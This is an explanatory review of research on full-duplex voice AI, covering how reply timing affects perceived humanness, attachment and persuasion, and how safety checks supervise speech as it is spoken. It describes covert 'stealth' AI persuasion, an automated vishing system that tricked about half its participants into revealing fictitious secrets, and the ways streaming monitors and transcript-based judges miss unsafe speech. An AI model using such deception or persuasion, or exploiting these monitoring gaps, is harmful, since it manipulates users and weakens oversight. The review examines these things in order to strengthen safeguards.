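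The measurements compare whole distributions, because averages can hide a great deal. Suppose a person speaks three syllables lasting 100, 180 and 320 milliseconds, and a machine speaks three lasting 180, 200 and 220. Both average 200 milliseconds, but the machine's rhythm is much more even. To calculate the distance d between them, pair the syllables off from shortest to longest, square the differences, average them and take the square root:

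d = √((80² + 20² + 100²) / 3) ≈ 75 milliseconds

The score then places the system between two sets of conversations:

score = 100 × d(T, A) / (d(T, R) + d(T, A))

T is the system, R is a set of human conversations that the participants enjoyed, and A is a contrasting set of either less successful human conversations or synthetic ones. If the machine above were 75 milliseconds from R and 50 from A, it would score 100 × 50 / 125 = 40. A score above 50 means the system is closer to R than to A.

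Conversations between people scored 73 for the pace of speech and the AI partners scored 39, with synthetic dialogue as the contrast. The next table shows how well each score agreed with the listeners' votes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| What the score covers | Contrast: less successful human conversations | Contrast: synthetic conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Length of syllables | 0.50 | 0.62 |
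| Pace, rhythm and turn-taking combined | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| How well each reply follows from what came before | 0.08 | −0.24 |

Syllable length did best by a wide margin. It is a kind of timing, but it is part of the voice rather than turn-taking, so a developer could improve it even in a system that waits for its turn. The combined score, which includes gaps, overlaps and each speaker's share of the conversation, did much worse. The main results give no separate figure for turn-taking, so this doesn't show that listeners ignore it. Listeners may also be responding to something else that varies with syllable length, so the syllable result doesn't show that adjusting syllables would make a voice seem human, and Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues don't claim that it does.

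The votes also compare machines only with other machines, so the more human of two voices may still be obviously artificial. With a minute or less of each conversation, the combined score couldn't reliably reproduce its own ranking of the four systems, even with all 56 callers. Human listeners may need less time, but this is another reason not to rely much on the ranking of systems in Li and colleagues' test, where no recording lasted more than about a minute.

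### Being polite to a computer

People can respond socially to a machine without mistaking it for a person. In 1994 Clifford Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber published *Computers Are Social Actors*, which gave the main theory of this behavior its name. In one of their experiments, people rated the performance of a computer that had tutored them. They gave kinder ratings when they answered on that computer than when they answered on a different one, as if to be polite to it. Nass and his colleagues argued that when a machine gives social cues such as language, people apply social rules automatically, without considering whether the rules make sense.

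Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani (2025), in *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, explain the theory's appeal by saying that human-like features make a machine feel familiar, so dealing with it takes less effort. On this account, a well-timed "mhm" would be another human-like cue. But the effect may fade as a technology becomes ordinary. In Evelien Heyselaar's repeat of the politeness experiment, published in 2023, participants were no kinder to the computer that had taught them. Heyselaar suggests that people treat machines socially while the technology is new. A voice that says "mhm" while its user talks is newer than a desktop computer and gives many more social cues, so it could still produce the effect, at least for a while.

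What people say about a machine can also differ from how they treat it. Alipour and colleagues describe an experiment by Philipp Kulms and Stefan Kopp in which participants said they trusted an agent more when it looked human, but decided whether to take its advice based on how good the advice was. Rating a voice as warm may therefore not change how a user behaves towards it.

A voice with nearly human timing could be more disturbing than one that plainly waits its turn, if the theory of the uncanny valley applies to conversation. The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970 that people like machines more as they become more human, until the machines are almost but not quite right and suddenly seem eerie. Alipour and colleagues found the evidence for this mixed even for faces and bodies, and one study of synthetic voices that they cite did not find the most human-sounding speech eerie. Most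 of the 53 studies they reviewed used still pictures or imagined situations, which cannot show how people react to a machine's turn-taking.

### What a quick reply means between people

If people do carry their social habits over to machines, the first question is what timing means between humans. The main study is *When People ‘Click,’ They Respond Faster to Each Other* (2022), by a Dartmouth College team led by Emma Templeton. In its first part, 66 people each had ten conversations with strangers. The faster the two people replied to each other, the more connected they felt. This feeling depended mainly on how quickly their partner answered, and less on their own speed.

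In *High-quality listening behaviors linked to social connection between strangers* (2025), people who listened well also tended to answer sooner, and the link was strongest for those who said encouraging things. Someone who gets quick replies from such a partner may feel close to them because of the attention rather than the speed, so a link between quick replies and closeness doesn't by itself show that speed creates the feeling.

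Templeton's team edited recordings of conversations to make the gaps shorter or longer, leaving the words and voices untouched. Listeners thought the speakers in the faster versions were more connected. This is good evidence that timing by itself changes a social judgement. The listeners were judging other people's relationships, though, and might react differently to a quick reply addressed to them.

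A long silence doesn't always mean that people feel disconnected. In *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends*, Templeton, Chang and colleagues (2023) recorded ten-minute conversations between 261 pairs of strangers and 65 pairs of friends. Afterwards the participants watched the recording and moved a slider to show how connected they had felt at each moment. The researchers looked at gaps of more than two seconds, about eight times the average in their recordings.

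| During a gap of more than two seconds | Strangers | Friends |
|---|---|---|
| How often such gaps occurred | Less often | More often |
| Feeling of connection going into the gap | Fell | Rose |
| Feeling of connection coming out of it | Fell further | No clear change |
| How it looked to outside raters | More awkward, especially when longer | Less awkward |
| Laughter during the gap | Less common | More common, and more genuine |
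| Next topic | More likely to be a new one | More likely to follow from the last |

The outside raters were three research assistants who watched 100 clips without knowing which pairs were friends. Their ratings matched what the participants had felt, which makes the difference more believable.

A new user on a booking line is presumably more like a stranger, so a two-second wait could be awkward. Someone who has talked to the same voice for months might give it more time. But the friends sat opposite each other and could laugh, gesture or look thoughtful, so their silences were often not empty. A phone user gets no such cues from a silent voice, and after two seconds may wonder whether the connection has dropped.

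Between people, a quick reply usually means that the listener has been following, because speed is hard to fake. The retrained PersonaPlex replies quickly because Kyutai rewarded it for speed. If users interpret its quick replies as they would a friend's, they will mistake a result of training for interest in them.

### When researchers change a machine's timing

Testing whether users read it that way requires experiments that change only the machine's timing. The clearest ones used written chatbots, and at first they seem to contradict Templeton's results. In 2018 Ulrich Gnewuch and colleagues had 79 people use a customer-service chatbot that either replied almost instantly or took longer over longer messages, as a person typing would. People found the slower version more human and were more satisfied with it.

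A delay probably makes a text chatbot seem more human because nobody can read a question and type a paragraph instantly. Voice systems that take more than a second to respond are slower than people, so they need to speed up to match human timing. A model could also become too fast, and answer a difficult personal question so promptly that the user notices.

In a laboratory experiment with 202 people that Gnewuch's team published in 2022, delayed replies made a chatbot seem more like a social presence to first-time users and less so to people who had used chatbots before. The experienced users may have taken the delay for slow software. If the same holds for speech, pauses designed to sound thoughtful could impress new users but annoy experienced ones.

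Work on robots suggests that people also tolerate some delay from a machine. Toshiyuki Shiwa and colleagues reported in 2008 that people preferred a talking robot to answer after about one second rather than immediately. One second would be late for a person and might even suggest a refusal. In a second experiment, people minded long delays less when the robot filled them with "etto", roughly the Japanese for "um". In 2025, Mykola Maslych and colleagues found much the same with characters in virtual reality. Delays of more than four seconds spoiled the conversation, but filling the time with a gesture or a few words made the replies seem faster.

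People may give a voice that says "um" better ratings because it seems human or because the filler shows that the software hasn't crashed. A progress bar also shows that software is still running, without seeming human, so better ratings don't prove that anyone is treating the voice as a person.

Templeton and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt awkward merely watching a robot and a human leave long gaps. Rudaz and colleagues review a study of older adults with a companion robot, in which slow replies and interruptions disrupted the conversation and frustrated the users. Frustration is a weak sign that people are treating a machine socially, however, because they also get frustrated with lifts and printers.

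There is less evidence about backchannels such as "mm-hmm". *RESPOND* (Lee, Andrist and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called TalkTive that used them with older adults being screened for memory and thinking problems, and reports that they made the users more engaged. In the paper's own pilot study, six people talked to a cascaded system for 10 to 12 minutes. They then adjusted two sliders until the conversation felt right, one for how often the system should backchannel and one for how readily it should take the floor.

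Most of the six participants chose a moderate number of backchannels, and three set the other slider to about 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale. They found the system "too pushy" when that slider was high. One participant said that moderate backchannels "felt like someone was listening", which is the kind of social response the theory predicts. But backchannels in the middle of a sentence were distracting. The speech recogniser delivered its words a quarter to half a second late, which may have caused some of the misplaced backchannels.

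Lee and colleagues say that six people are too few. Everyone also tried the default setting first. Participants knew what the sliders did, so anyone who turned up the backchannels was likely to find the voice more attentive. Jeon and Choi's pilot study of how different characters should handle interruptions was just as small. It used a language model to classify what each interruption meant, and nobody checked those classifications against human judgments. The two pilots do show that a larger experiment should vary the voice's role and the placement of each "mhm", as well as the number.

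Most of these experiments measured liking, comfort or engagement. Gnewuch's team did ask about humanness, but they studied written conversation, which has no overlap or intonation. An experiment with a full-duplex voice would need to ask users both how human the voice seemed and how much they enjoyed talking to it. Those answers could easily differ, because a voice that interrupts now and then might seem more human but less pleasant.

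### Becoming attached

Attachment takes longer to develop than any of these experiments lasted. The best evidence comes from two studies that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published in March 2025. In one, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging, more emotionally expressive voice) and a kind of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning use that people find hard to control.

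The first version of the paper reported that people who used either voice seemed less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, after adjusting for how much they used the chatbot. The advantage shrank among heavy users, particularly with the neutral voice. A revised version reported no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes. In every condition, people who used the chatbot more tended to have worse outcomes.

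The disagreement between the versions suggests that any effect of voice was small or depended on the analysis. The link with heavy use is more consistent but harder to interpret, because the researchers chose who got a voice but not how long each person talked to it. Heavy use may make people lonelier, lonely people may use a chatbot more, or both.

In the other study, Jason Phang and colleagues used software to look for signs of emotion in more than three million ChatGPT conversations, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, and very heavy users were more likely to describe themselves as dependent. If strong attachment is concentrated in a few people, an average across a trial could miss it. The trial's 981 participants were spread over nine combinations of voice and conversation, so each combination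 had only about 109 people, and perhaps hardly any who were likely to become strongly attached.

Neither study provides much evidence about human-like timing, because both used the turn-based Advanced Voice Mode. The neutral and engaging voices differed in tone and manner but took turns in the same way. Neither voice said "mhm" while users talked about a bad day, and either could interrupt when users paused to collect themselves.

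A full-duplex voice can wait through that pause, which might matter most in personal conversation. OpenAI tested GPT-Live for signs of encouraging emotional reliance before releasing it, and promised in the launch announcement to keep measuring reliance among real users. The announcement contains no results from that monitoring, which had not yet properly begun.

Timing could also increase attachment without making a voice seem more human, if smoother turn-taking leads people to talk for longer and long use makes some of them dependent. OpenAI reports that total voice use has grown since GPT-Live's release, but that isn't enough to tell whether this is happening, because the growth could come from many people talking a little more or a few talking much more.

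## Whether human-like timing makes a voice more persuasive

People can enjoy talking to a voice, and even grow attached to it, without believing what it tells them, so persuasion is a separate question. The claim to test is that making only a system's gaps, backchannels and handling of interruptions more human-like, while keeping its words and voice the same, will change what people believe or do.

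Suppose the rail enquiry system recommends a flexible ticket that costs £20 more. One version murmurs "mhm" while the caller explains their doubts, then replies after 0.2 seconds. Another gives the same replies in the same voice, but waits 1.5 seconds and never says "mhm". If callers buy more flexible tickets from the first version, its timing has made it more persuasive.

### Five ways timing could persuade

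| Route | How it would work | What an experiment should find |
|---|---|---|
| Liking and trust | Prompt replies and well-placed "mhm"s make the voice pleasant, and people take advice more readily from someone they like | Beliefs change most in the people whose trust rises most |
| Less time to think | The voice moves on before the listener has thought of an objection | Weak arguments gain more than strong ones, and the effect fades sooner |
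| Rewarded disclosure | An "mhm" after each personal detail encourages another | People reveal more, but change their minds more only if the system uses what they reveal |
| Hesitation as sincerity | A short delay or an "um" makes an answer sound considered | Slightly slower replies persuade more, especially on difficult or personal questions |
| Control of the floor | A voice that talks through objections leaves people less chance to make them | Beliefs change more as the listener's share of the talking falls |

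Some of these routes have opposite effects. A very fast reply leaves the listener less time to think, but it may also sound glib. An "um" may sound sincere or merely unsure. A test of human-like timing as a whole could therefore show no effect because two real effects cancelled out.

Because most assistants yield by default, a developer who wanted to exploit control of the floor would have to change that setting.

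### What persuades people in text

Most research on AI persuasion uses typed conversation, but it still shows how large the effects can be and what drives them.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had UK adults discuss a political issue with a model that tried to change their minds. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by about 10 percentage points, compared with about 7 for a single written message from the same model. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. Conversation evidently persuades better than a single message, but the advantage may have nothing to do with timing, because a model in conversation can answer a person's particular objections.

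*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI moved opinions by about 14 points, compared with about 8 for the debaters. The researchers then coached the debaters, and separately restricted the AI to human writing speed and message length.

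| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before each message | Persuasive effect compared with the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 s | – |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 s | 4.2 points lower |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 s | 4.1 points lower |
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 s | 6.0 points lower |

The restrictions made the AI seem more human, by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale, but less persuasive. The experiment couldn't separate the effect of delay from that of length, because the restrictions made messages both slower and shorter. Length probably mattered more, since the restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* likewise attributes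 the models' success to factual claims and evidence, not all accurate, rather than to psychological techniques.

The experiment also partly tests the idea that speed leaves people less time to think. If long, instant messages make it harder to come up with objections, the AI's effect should fade sooner than the human persuaders', because opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade sooner. But five to ten months later, 14% of the AI's original effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders', so the AI's influence had not faded faster.

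These results may not carry over to speech. At 150 words a minute, a voice would need about two minutes to deliver the AI's average message of 294 words. Few listeners would put up with that, so a spoken AI probably can't overwhelm people with facts as a written one can. Timing might then matter more in speech than in text, or spoken AI might be less persuasive.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that the effects of AI conversations on people's attitudes and on their behaviour were uncorrelated. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes, but the least effective way to get them to sign a petition. If facts do less to change behaviour, rapport might do more, though these experiments didn't test timing.

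Persuasion also requires that the topic come up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use in everyday life. For some of them, it covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's by 0.36. Basic income never came up for 40 percent of the stealth group.

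Smooth timing could therefore increase a voice's influence indirectly, by leading people to talk to it more, which is also how it might increase attachment. An experiment that gives everyone one conversation of fixed length would not detect this effect.

### Does a voice persuade better than text?

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes a test of how persuasive the model's voice was, with more than 3,800 participants in US states with safe Senate seats. Some listened to a recorded clip of the AI or a human, and others had a conversation with one of them. The AI's clips shifted people's party preferences 78% as much as the human clips did, and its conversations 65% as much as the human conversations. A week later, the AI's effects were close to zero. OpenAI rated the voice a low persuasion risk, while GPT‑4o's text just reached its medium category.

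The AI fell further behind the human speakers in conversation than in clips, which involve no turn-taking. Clumsy timing could explain this, although slow replies are not an obvious cause, because GPT-4o could answer speech in 0.32 seconds on average. The AI may also have been worse at answering live objections. OpenAI gives no margins of error for the two percentages.

Marketing researchers who compared voice assistants with text reached conflicting results. In *Is voice really persuasive?* (2022), an experiment with 450 people, the text assistant seemed more human-like than the voice assistants, and this improved people's attitudes to the brand and willingness to buy. The voice took more mental effort to follow, which could make people more aware that the assistant was trying to persuade them. Voorveld and Araujo also found, in *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and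 Persuasion*, that people considered recommendations on a screen the most persuasive.

A better voice may reverse this. In *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (2025), 212 people received a camera recommendation from an assistant. A voice that matched its intonation to what the listener already knew gave people a better opinion of the brand than text did, partly because it seemed more human and personal. This is evidence for an effect of intonation, which is part of the voice rather than turn-taking.

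Comparing voice with text is also a poor way to study timing because people and models say different things in each. In *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (2026), spoken debates contained more words and more repetition than typed ones, but also a wider range of ideas.

An AI can persuade people in spoken conversation even when the turn-taking is very unnatural. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), a model changed the minds of 24 people in spoken conversations of exactly four turns, with no clip longer than 30 seconds. The participants could also read a transcript as they talked, so the experiment doesn't show what the speech added.

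### When only the voice changes

Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva (2024), in *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making*, asked people which of two meals sounded more appealing. In the main comparison, an older synthetic voice described one meal and a more natural neural voice described the other. Participants tended to choose the meal described by the neural voice, with a small-to-medium effect, yet they ranked the presentation among the least important reasons for their choice. The neural voices were also easier to understand and spoke at 150 or 180 words a minute, against 100 for the older voice, so clarity or pace may have caused the preference. Even an effect of pace would not be evidence about turn-taking, because the participants did not converse with the voices.

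Health advice should be a harder test of persuasion than a choice between two similar meals, which is easy to sway. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) compared a human-like and a machine-like voice giving such advice. Each of the 81 participants read descriptions of eight invented patients. For each patient, they chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A synthetic voice then recommended a diagnosis in two or three sentences of German, agreeing with the participant half the time. Afterwards, participants chose a diagnosis and rated their confidence again.

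Every participant heard both voices. The human-like voice was expressive, with audible breaths and hesitations such as "ähm", while the machine-like voice was lower, slower and flatter. The researchers had scripted every recommendation, so the words were the same apart from the hesitations.

The advice itself had a large effect. Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the voice contradicted them, but in 1.2% when it agreed. Agreement raised their confidence by 0.96 points and contradiction lowered it by 0.09, a difference of about one point. The table shows whether this difference and two other effects depended on the voice.

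| Difference between contradiction and agreement | Human-like voice | Machine-like voice | Comparison of the two voices (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in confidence (agreement minus contradiction) | 0.99 points | 1.03 points | −0.05 points (−0.33 to 0.24) |
| Time to decide (contradiction divided by agreement) | 1.74 | 1.90 | ratio of 0.92 (0.75 to 1.13) |
| Odds of changing the diagnosis (contradiction divided by agreement) | 440 | 120 | ratio of 3.66 (0.34 to 38.99) |

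The voices did not differ clearly on any measure. For confidence, the interval rules out a large effect but not a modest one, since the human-like voice could have increased the one-point difference by up to 0.24. The interval for changed diagnoses is too wide to rule out much, because participants changed their minds after only 4 of 324 agreements.

The most direct sign of persuasion is how often people gave up their own diagnosis after being contradicted. The coefficients that Röthlingshöfer and colleagues report imply a rate of about 45% for the human-like voice and 42% for the machine-like one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

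Participants rated the human-like voice as more trustworthy, but they were not noticeably more likely to follow its advice. This is evidence against the idea that a warm, human-like voice makes advice much more influential, and it weakens the case that voices persuade by being liked and trusted. The voice's "ähm" also gave it no obvious advantage, although a benefit from hesitation could have cancelled out some other effect of the voice.

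A more convincing voice might do better, since participants rated both voices as fairly artificial. Most participants were under 35, and they were judging fictional patients rather than their own symptoms. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues did not register their analysis plan in advance.

The experiment did not test the effects of conversational timing. Participants listened to recordings, so they couldn't interrupt the voice, hear it say "mhm" or wait for it to answer them. A voice that doesn't persuade people through its sound could still persuade them by replying quickly or holding the floor.

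### Selling, canvassing and fraud

Political campaigns used automated calls long before the calls could respond to listeners. In *Do Robotic Calls from Credible Sources Influence Voter Turnout or Vote Choice?* (2012), Shaw, Green and colleagues found that a recorded message affected neither turnout nor vote choice. Kling and Stratmann found that partisan calls in 2014 produced three extra votes for every thousand people called. These results are a poor guide to what AI agents could achieve, because the agents can answer questions and objections.

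Researchers have tested conversational agents outside the laboratory and over the phone, but they have varied the voice and wording instead of the timing. *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on voice chatbots in which statements persuaded customers better than questions did, and gentle or stern tones worked better than a flirtatious one. The apparent age of the voice made no overall difference. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, AI agents discussed politics with 4,300 people in live phone calls, using the same prompt but a randomly chosen male or female voice. Researchers could randomise the length of the gaps between turns in the same way.

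Fraud depends less on changing people's beliefs than on getting them to reveal information. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tested ViKing, an automated system for phone scams. The study recruited 240 people online, who each played a company secretary and took three calls. In one of the calls, ViKing impersonated someone such as an IT support specialist and asked for a password, a social security number or the chief executive's phone number, all fictitious.

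ViKing obtained the information from 124 of the 240 people, or 52%. Warnings greatly reduced its success. Of the 60 people who received no warning, 46 gave the information away, compared with 35, 23 and 20 out of 60 in the groups given increasingly strict instructions.

ViKing was a cascaded system that stopped listening while it spoke, so it couldn't backchannel or respond to an interruption. A scam of this kind therefore doesn't need human-like timing to work. Better timing might still have fooled more people, but the study couldn't test this because ViKing handled every call the same way. The participants, who played a secretary with made-up secrets, may also have been less careful than they would be with their own secrets.

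A voice that murmurs "mhm" might encourage people to reveal more. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which people found agents that supported both interruptions and backchannels more natural and engaging than agents that took strict turns. But people can find an agent engaging without disclosing more to it, and can disclose more without being persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment with video conversations in which adding attentive, non-judgmental listening didn't increase persuasion.

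### An experiment that would isolate timing

A suitable experiment would use one model, one voice and one set of arguments, and randomly assign each participant to one setting of each of these:

- **Gap length.** The system replies after 0.2 or 1.2 seconds.
- **Backchannels.** It stays silent while the participant talks, or says "mhm" where a human listener might.
- **Yielding.** It stops when the participant interrupts, or finishes its sentence first.

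This design gives eight versions, and every participant contributes to all three comparisons. Participants would state their beliefs before the conversation, immediately afterwards and several weeks later. They would also make a real choice, such as whether to donate part of their payment, because actions don't always follow beliefs. Measuring their trust, how much they disclosed and their share of the talking would help to identify how timing affects persuasion. Including some weak arguments would show whether speed makes those arguments more persuasive.

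Keeping the words the same is difficult in a live conversation. If a longer gap prompts someone to raise another objection, the model will answer it, and the content will change. A fixed set of replies avoids this but can sound unresponsive. Researchers could run scripted conversations to isolate timing and free ones to measure its full effect, including any change in what people and the model say.

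GPT-Live would be a poor choice of system because outside researchers can't adjust how it handles interruptions, according to *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026). Pipecat and LiveKit, two toolkits for building voice agents, let them adjust this. By default, a Pipecat agent stops after 0.2 seconds of speech from the user and a LiveKit agent after 0.5 seconds. Researchers could check whether the settings work using the same study's method, which was to play interruptions and backchannels to each agent, and at some moments play nothing to find out how often the agent stopped on its own.

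The experiment would need to be large. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, the effect of the openly persuasive conversation had a standard error of 0.027, with 1,406 people in the comparison. Suppose human-like timing increased that effect by a tenth, or 0.036 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers need a standard error no larger than the effect divided by 2.8. If opinions vary as much in spoken experiments as they did in that typed one, the number of people required is

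N ≈ 1,406 × (2.8 × 0.027 / 0.036)² ≈ 6,200

Detecting an increase of a fifth would take only about 1,550 people. The follow-up would need about 39,000 to detect the smaller effect if 40% of it remained after a few weeks.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether human-like timing makes a voice more persuasive. In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) point to "clear gaps" in research on how users experience full-duplex speech. The closest study is *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych and colleagues, 2025), in which 54 participants talked in virtual reality to characters that took 1.5 to 6.5 seconds to reply. The delay affected how much participants trusted the characters and whether they wanted to keep talking. But even the fastest character was far slower than a person, and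 people can trust a character without changing their minds because of what it says.

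## Supervising speech while it is being spoken

A company that runs a text chatbot can check a whole reply before showing it, and the user only waits a little longer. A cascaded voice system can also check its written reply before reading it aloud. A full-duplex model has no finished reply to check, because it is still composing the sentence while the caller listens. Checking the speech before it reaches the caller lengthens the pause before the model's speech is heard, but if the check runs as the model speaks, the caller may hear the words before the check can stop them.

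### What a delay buys

To check speech before the caller hears it, a developer has to hold it in a buffer. Suppose the rail enquiry system normally answers after 0.2 seconds and speaks 2.5 words a second. Its safety check needs 1.5 seconds of a harmful sentence to recognise the problem and another 0.3 seconds to decide. With a buffer of b seconds,

reply delay = 0.2 + b

harmful speech heard = 1.5 + 0.3 − b (or zero, if b is longer than 1.8 seconds)

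| Buffer | Reply delay | Harmful speech the caller hears |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 s | 1.8 s (four or five words) |
| 0.5 s | 0.7 s | 1.3 s (about three words) |
| 1 s | 1.2 s | 0.8 s (two words) |
| 1.8 s | 2.0 s | None |

A half-second buffer makes the system sound as if it is about to refuse, and it still lets three words through. The longest buffer stops everything but makes every harmless reply ten times slower. It would also delay each "mhm" by 1.8 seconds, and by then the caller would be saying something else.

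A buffer complicates interruptions too. OpenAI's developer guide *Control a GPT-Live session from your server* says to clear any buffered sound when the user interrupts. It also says that speech discarded by a check stays in the model's record of the conversation, so the model may carry on as if the user had heard it. For most applications, OpenAI recommends checking transcripts while the conversation continues and using a buffer only when a check has to happen before the user hears the speech.

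Faster checks solve only part of the problem. *Kelp* (2025) describes a small detector that runs inside a language model and adds less than half a millisecond of delay. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) stresses that a check running alongside a model must keep up with it. This should be easy in speech, which has only three or four text tokens a second, leaving at least 250 milliseconds to check each one. The 0.3 seconds in the example could so shrink to almost nothing.

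The other 1.5 seconds are harder to remove because a sentence's meaning can change as it goes on. "You can stop taking the tablets" is dangerous advice for some patients, but it may continue "once your doctor agrees". *FreoStream* (2026) reports that checks on unfinished text often block harmless content on sensitive subjects and miss harm that is only implied. *SentGuard* (2026) waits for each complete sentence and releases it only if it passes. This wait is short for text, which a model can write very quickly, but a ten-word spoken sentence lasts four seconds. A full-duplex model can't produce its speech far in advance, because what it should say next depends on what the user does. All four methods were designed for written output, so their accuracy may not carry over to speech.

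### How OpenAI supervises GPT-Live

According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-Live's safeguards check what the user and the model say during the conversation. If they detect something potentially unsafe, they can steer the model towards a safer reply, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show sources of support on the screen. In higher-risk cases, they can end the call. OpenAI may also notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if there are signs of possible self-harm.

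For developers, OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* describes a milder step, in which moderation cuts off the rest of the spoken response but leaves the call open. None of these measures can take back words the user has already heard. The system card doesn't report how quickly the safeguards react or how much unsafe speech gets through first, which would be the most useful figures for judging them.

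Part of this supervision is easier when the voice model hands hard questions to a background model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judged that, without this help, neither GPT-Live model could plausibly reach the company's "High" level of risk in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. The background model's work reflects its own safety training, and it answers in text, which a developer can check in full before passing it to the voice model. But OpenAI trained GPT-Live to paraphrase the results it reads out, and it can keep talking while a developer reviews them, so a check on the written answer doesn't cover everything the user hears.

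After launch, OpenAI applies the same monitoring, review and enforcement to GPT-Live as to its text models. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still depend on separate turns, so a server has to infer turns in the continuous conversation from partial transcripts and timing. It may revise the latest turn as more speech arrives. Settling on a turn too early fragments the record, while waiting too long delays everything that depends on the transcript.

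A short "mm hmm" from the assistant may not get its own entry in this record. Usually that won't matter, but an acknowledgement can be the unsafe part of a conversation. Kyutai's retrained PersonaPlex answered a harmful request with encouraging noises, which a check of only the substantial turns could miss.

### What the safety scores cover

OpenAI tested GPT-Live on recordings from users who had agreed to share them and on synthetic prompts written to be difficult. The table shows scores for four of the categories, from 0 to 1, where higher is safer.

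| Category | Users' prompts: Advanced Voice Mode | Users' prompts: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts: Advanced Voice Mode | Synthetic prompts: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |

GPT-Live-1 did at least as well as the older model on every measure except emotional reliance with users' prompts. OpenAI describes that fall, from 0.88 to 0.82, as slight and not statistically significant. The result isn't very reassuring, though, because OpenAI built these tests around cases that the older models had handled imperfectly, which should have favoured the new one.

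The system card doesn't give the number of prompts. If each score is a simple pass rate and OpenAI compared the two models as independent samples, a fall of this size would be statistically significant with about 270 prompts or more. The set was therefore probably smaller than that, and the test could easily have missed a real decline.

On synthetic prompts, the emotional-reliance score rose from 0.72 to 0.91. OpenAI considers the two kinds of test complementary, since synthetic prompts cover clear and rare cases, while users' prompts include more ambiguity and longer histories. Reliance tends to appear in long, ambiguous conversations, so the score on users' prompts probably deserves more weight here.

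Neither score measures how attached users become. In an earlier addendum to its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI says that a language model grades each reply on whether it breaks the company's policies, including those on unhealthy dependence. A voice model whose replies all pass could still leave some users dependent on it, and only a study that follows users over time could detect this.

### What a transcript leaves out

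OpenAI calls these tests "voice-native", but it transcribed recordings of users' prompts before generating and grading the model's replies. The synthetic tests did use audio, generated from written prompts.

"I'm fine" looks the same in a transcript whether someone says it brightly and at once or in a flat voice after a four-second pause. The transcript also doesn't show whether the AI waited for someone who was struggling to speak or talked over them.

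Transcripts also contain errors. In OpenAI's older Realtime API, a separate model transcribes the user's speech, and OpenAI cautions that the transcript may differ from what the voice model interpreted. A monitor reading the transcript could therefore approve a request that the voice model interpreted differently. GPT-Live provides its own transcripts, which can also contain errors.

Ivry and Watanabe (2026), in *LALM-as-a-Judge*, measured how much transcription errors matter. They made 24,000 versions of 100 synthetic conversations, each with one unsafe turn, and asked AI judges to score their safety from 0 to 1. They measured each judge's sensitivity by how far its score fell at the severity level that was hardest for it to detect. A text-only judge's score fell by 0.457 with exact transcripts but by only about 0.28 with automatic ones. The better of the two transcription programs got fewer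 than 2% of the words in the unsafe turns wrong. Ivry and Watanabe suggest that only a few words make a turn unsafe, so a single error can remove the evidence.

Giving the judge audio as well as the transcript helped some models but not others. The best of the three audio models in the main comparison reached 0.28 with exact transcripts, about the same as the text-only judge with flawed transcripts. Audio did make the judges better at ranking cases by severity for some kinds of harm, particularly hate and deception.

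### Whether safety tests score timing

Performance benchmarks such as τ-Voice, by Ray and colleagues, score timing, but published safety tests seem to leave the system's own timing unscored.

*When Patients Cut In* (2026) comes close by extending safety tests of medical AI to interruptions, which, according to the paper, such tests rarely treat as a main condition. A patient who cuts in may never hear the advice about follow-up or when to seek further help, much like the user who said "okay, thanks" before the warning about alcohol. In these tests, the harm comes from what the interruption keeps the patient from hearing.

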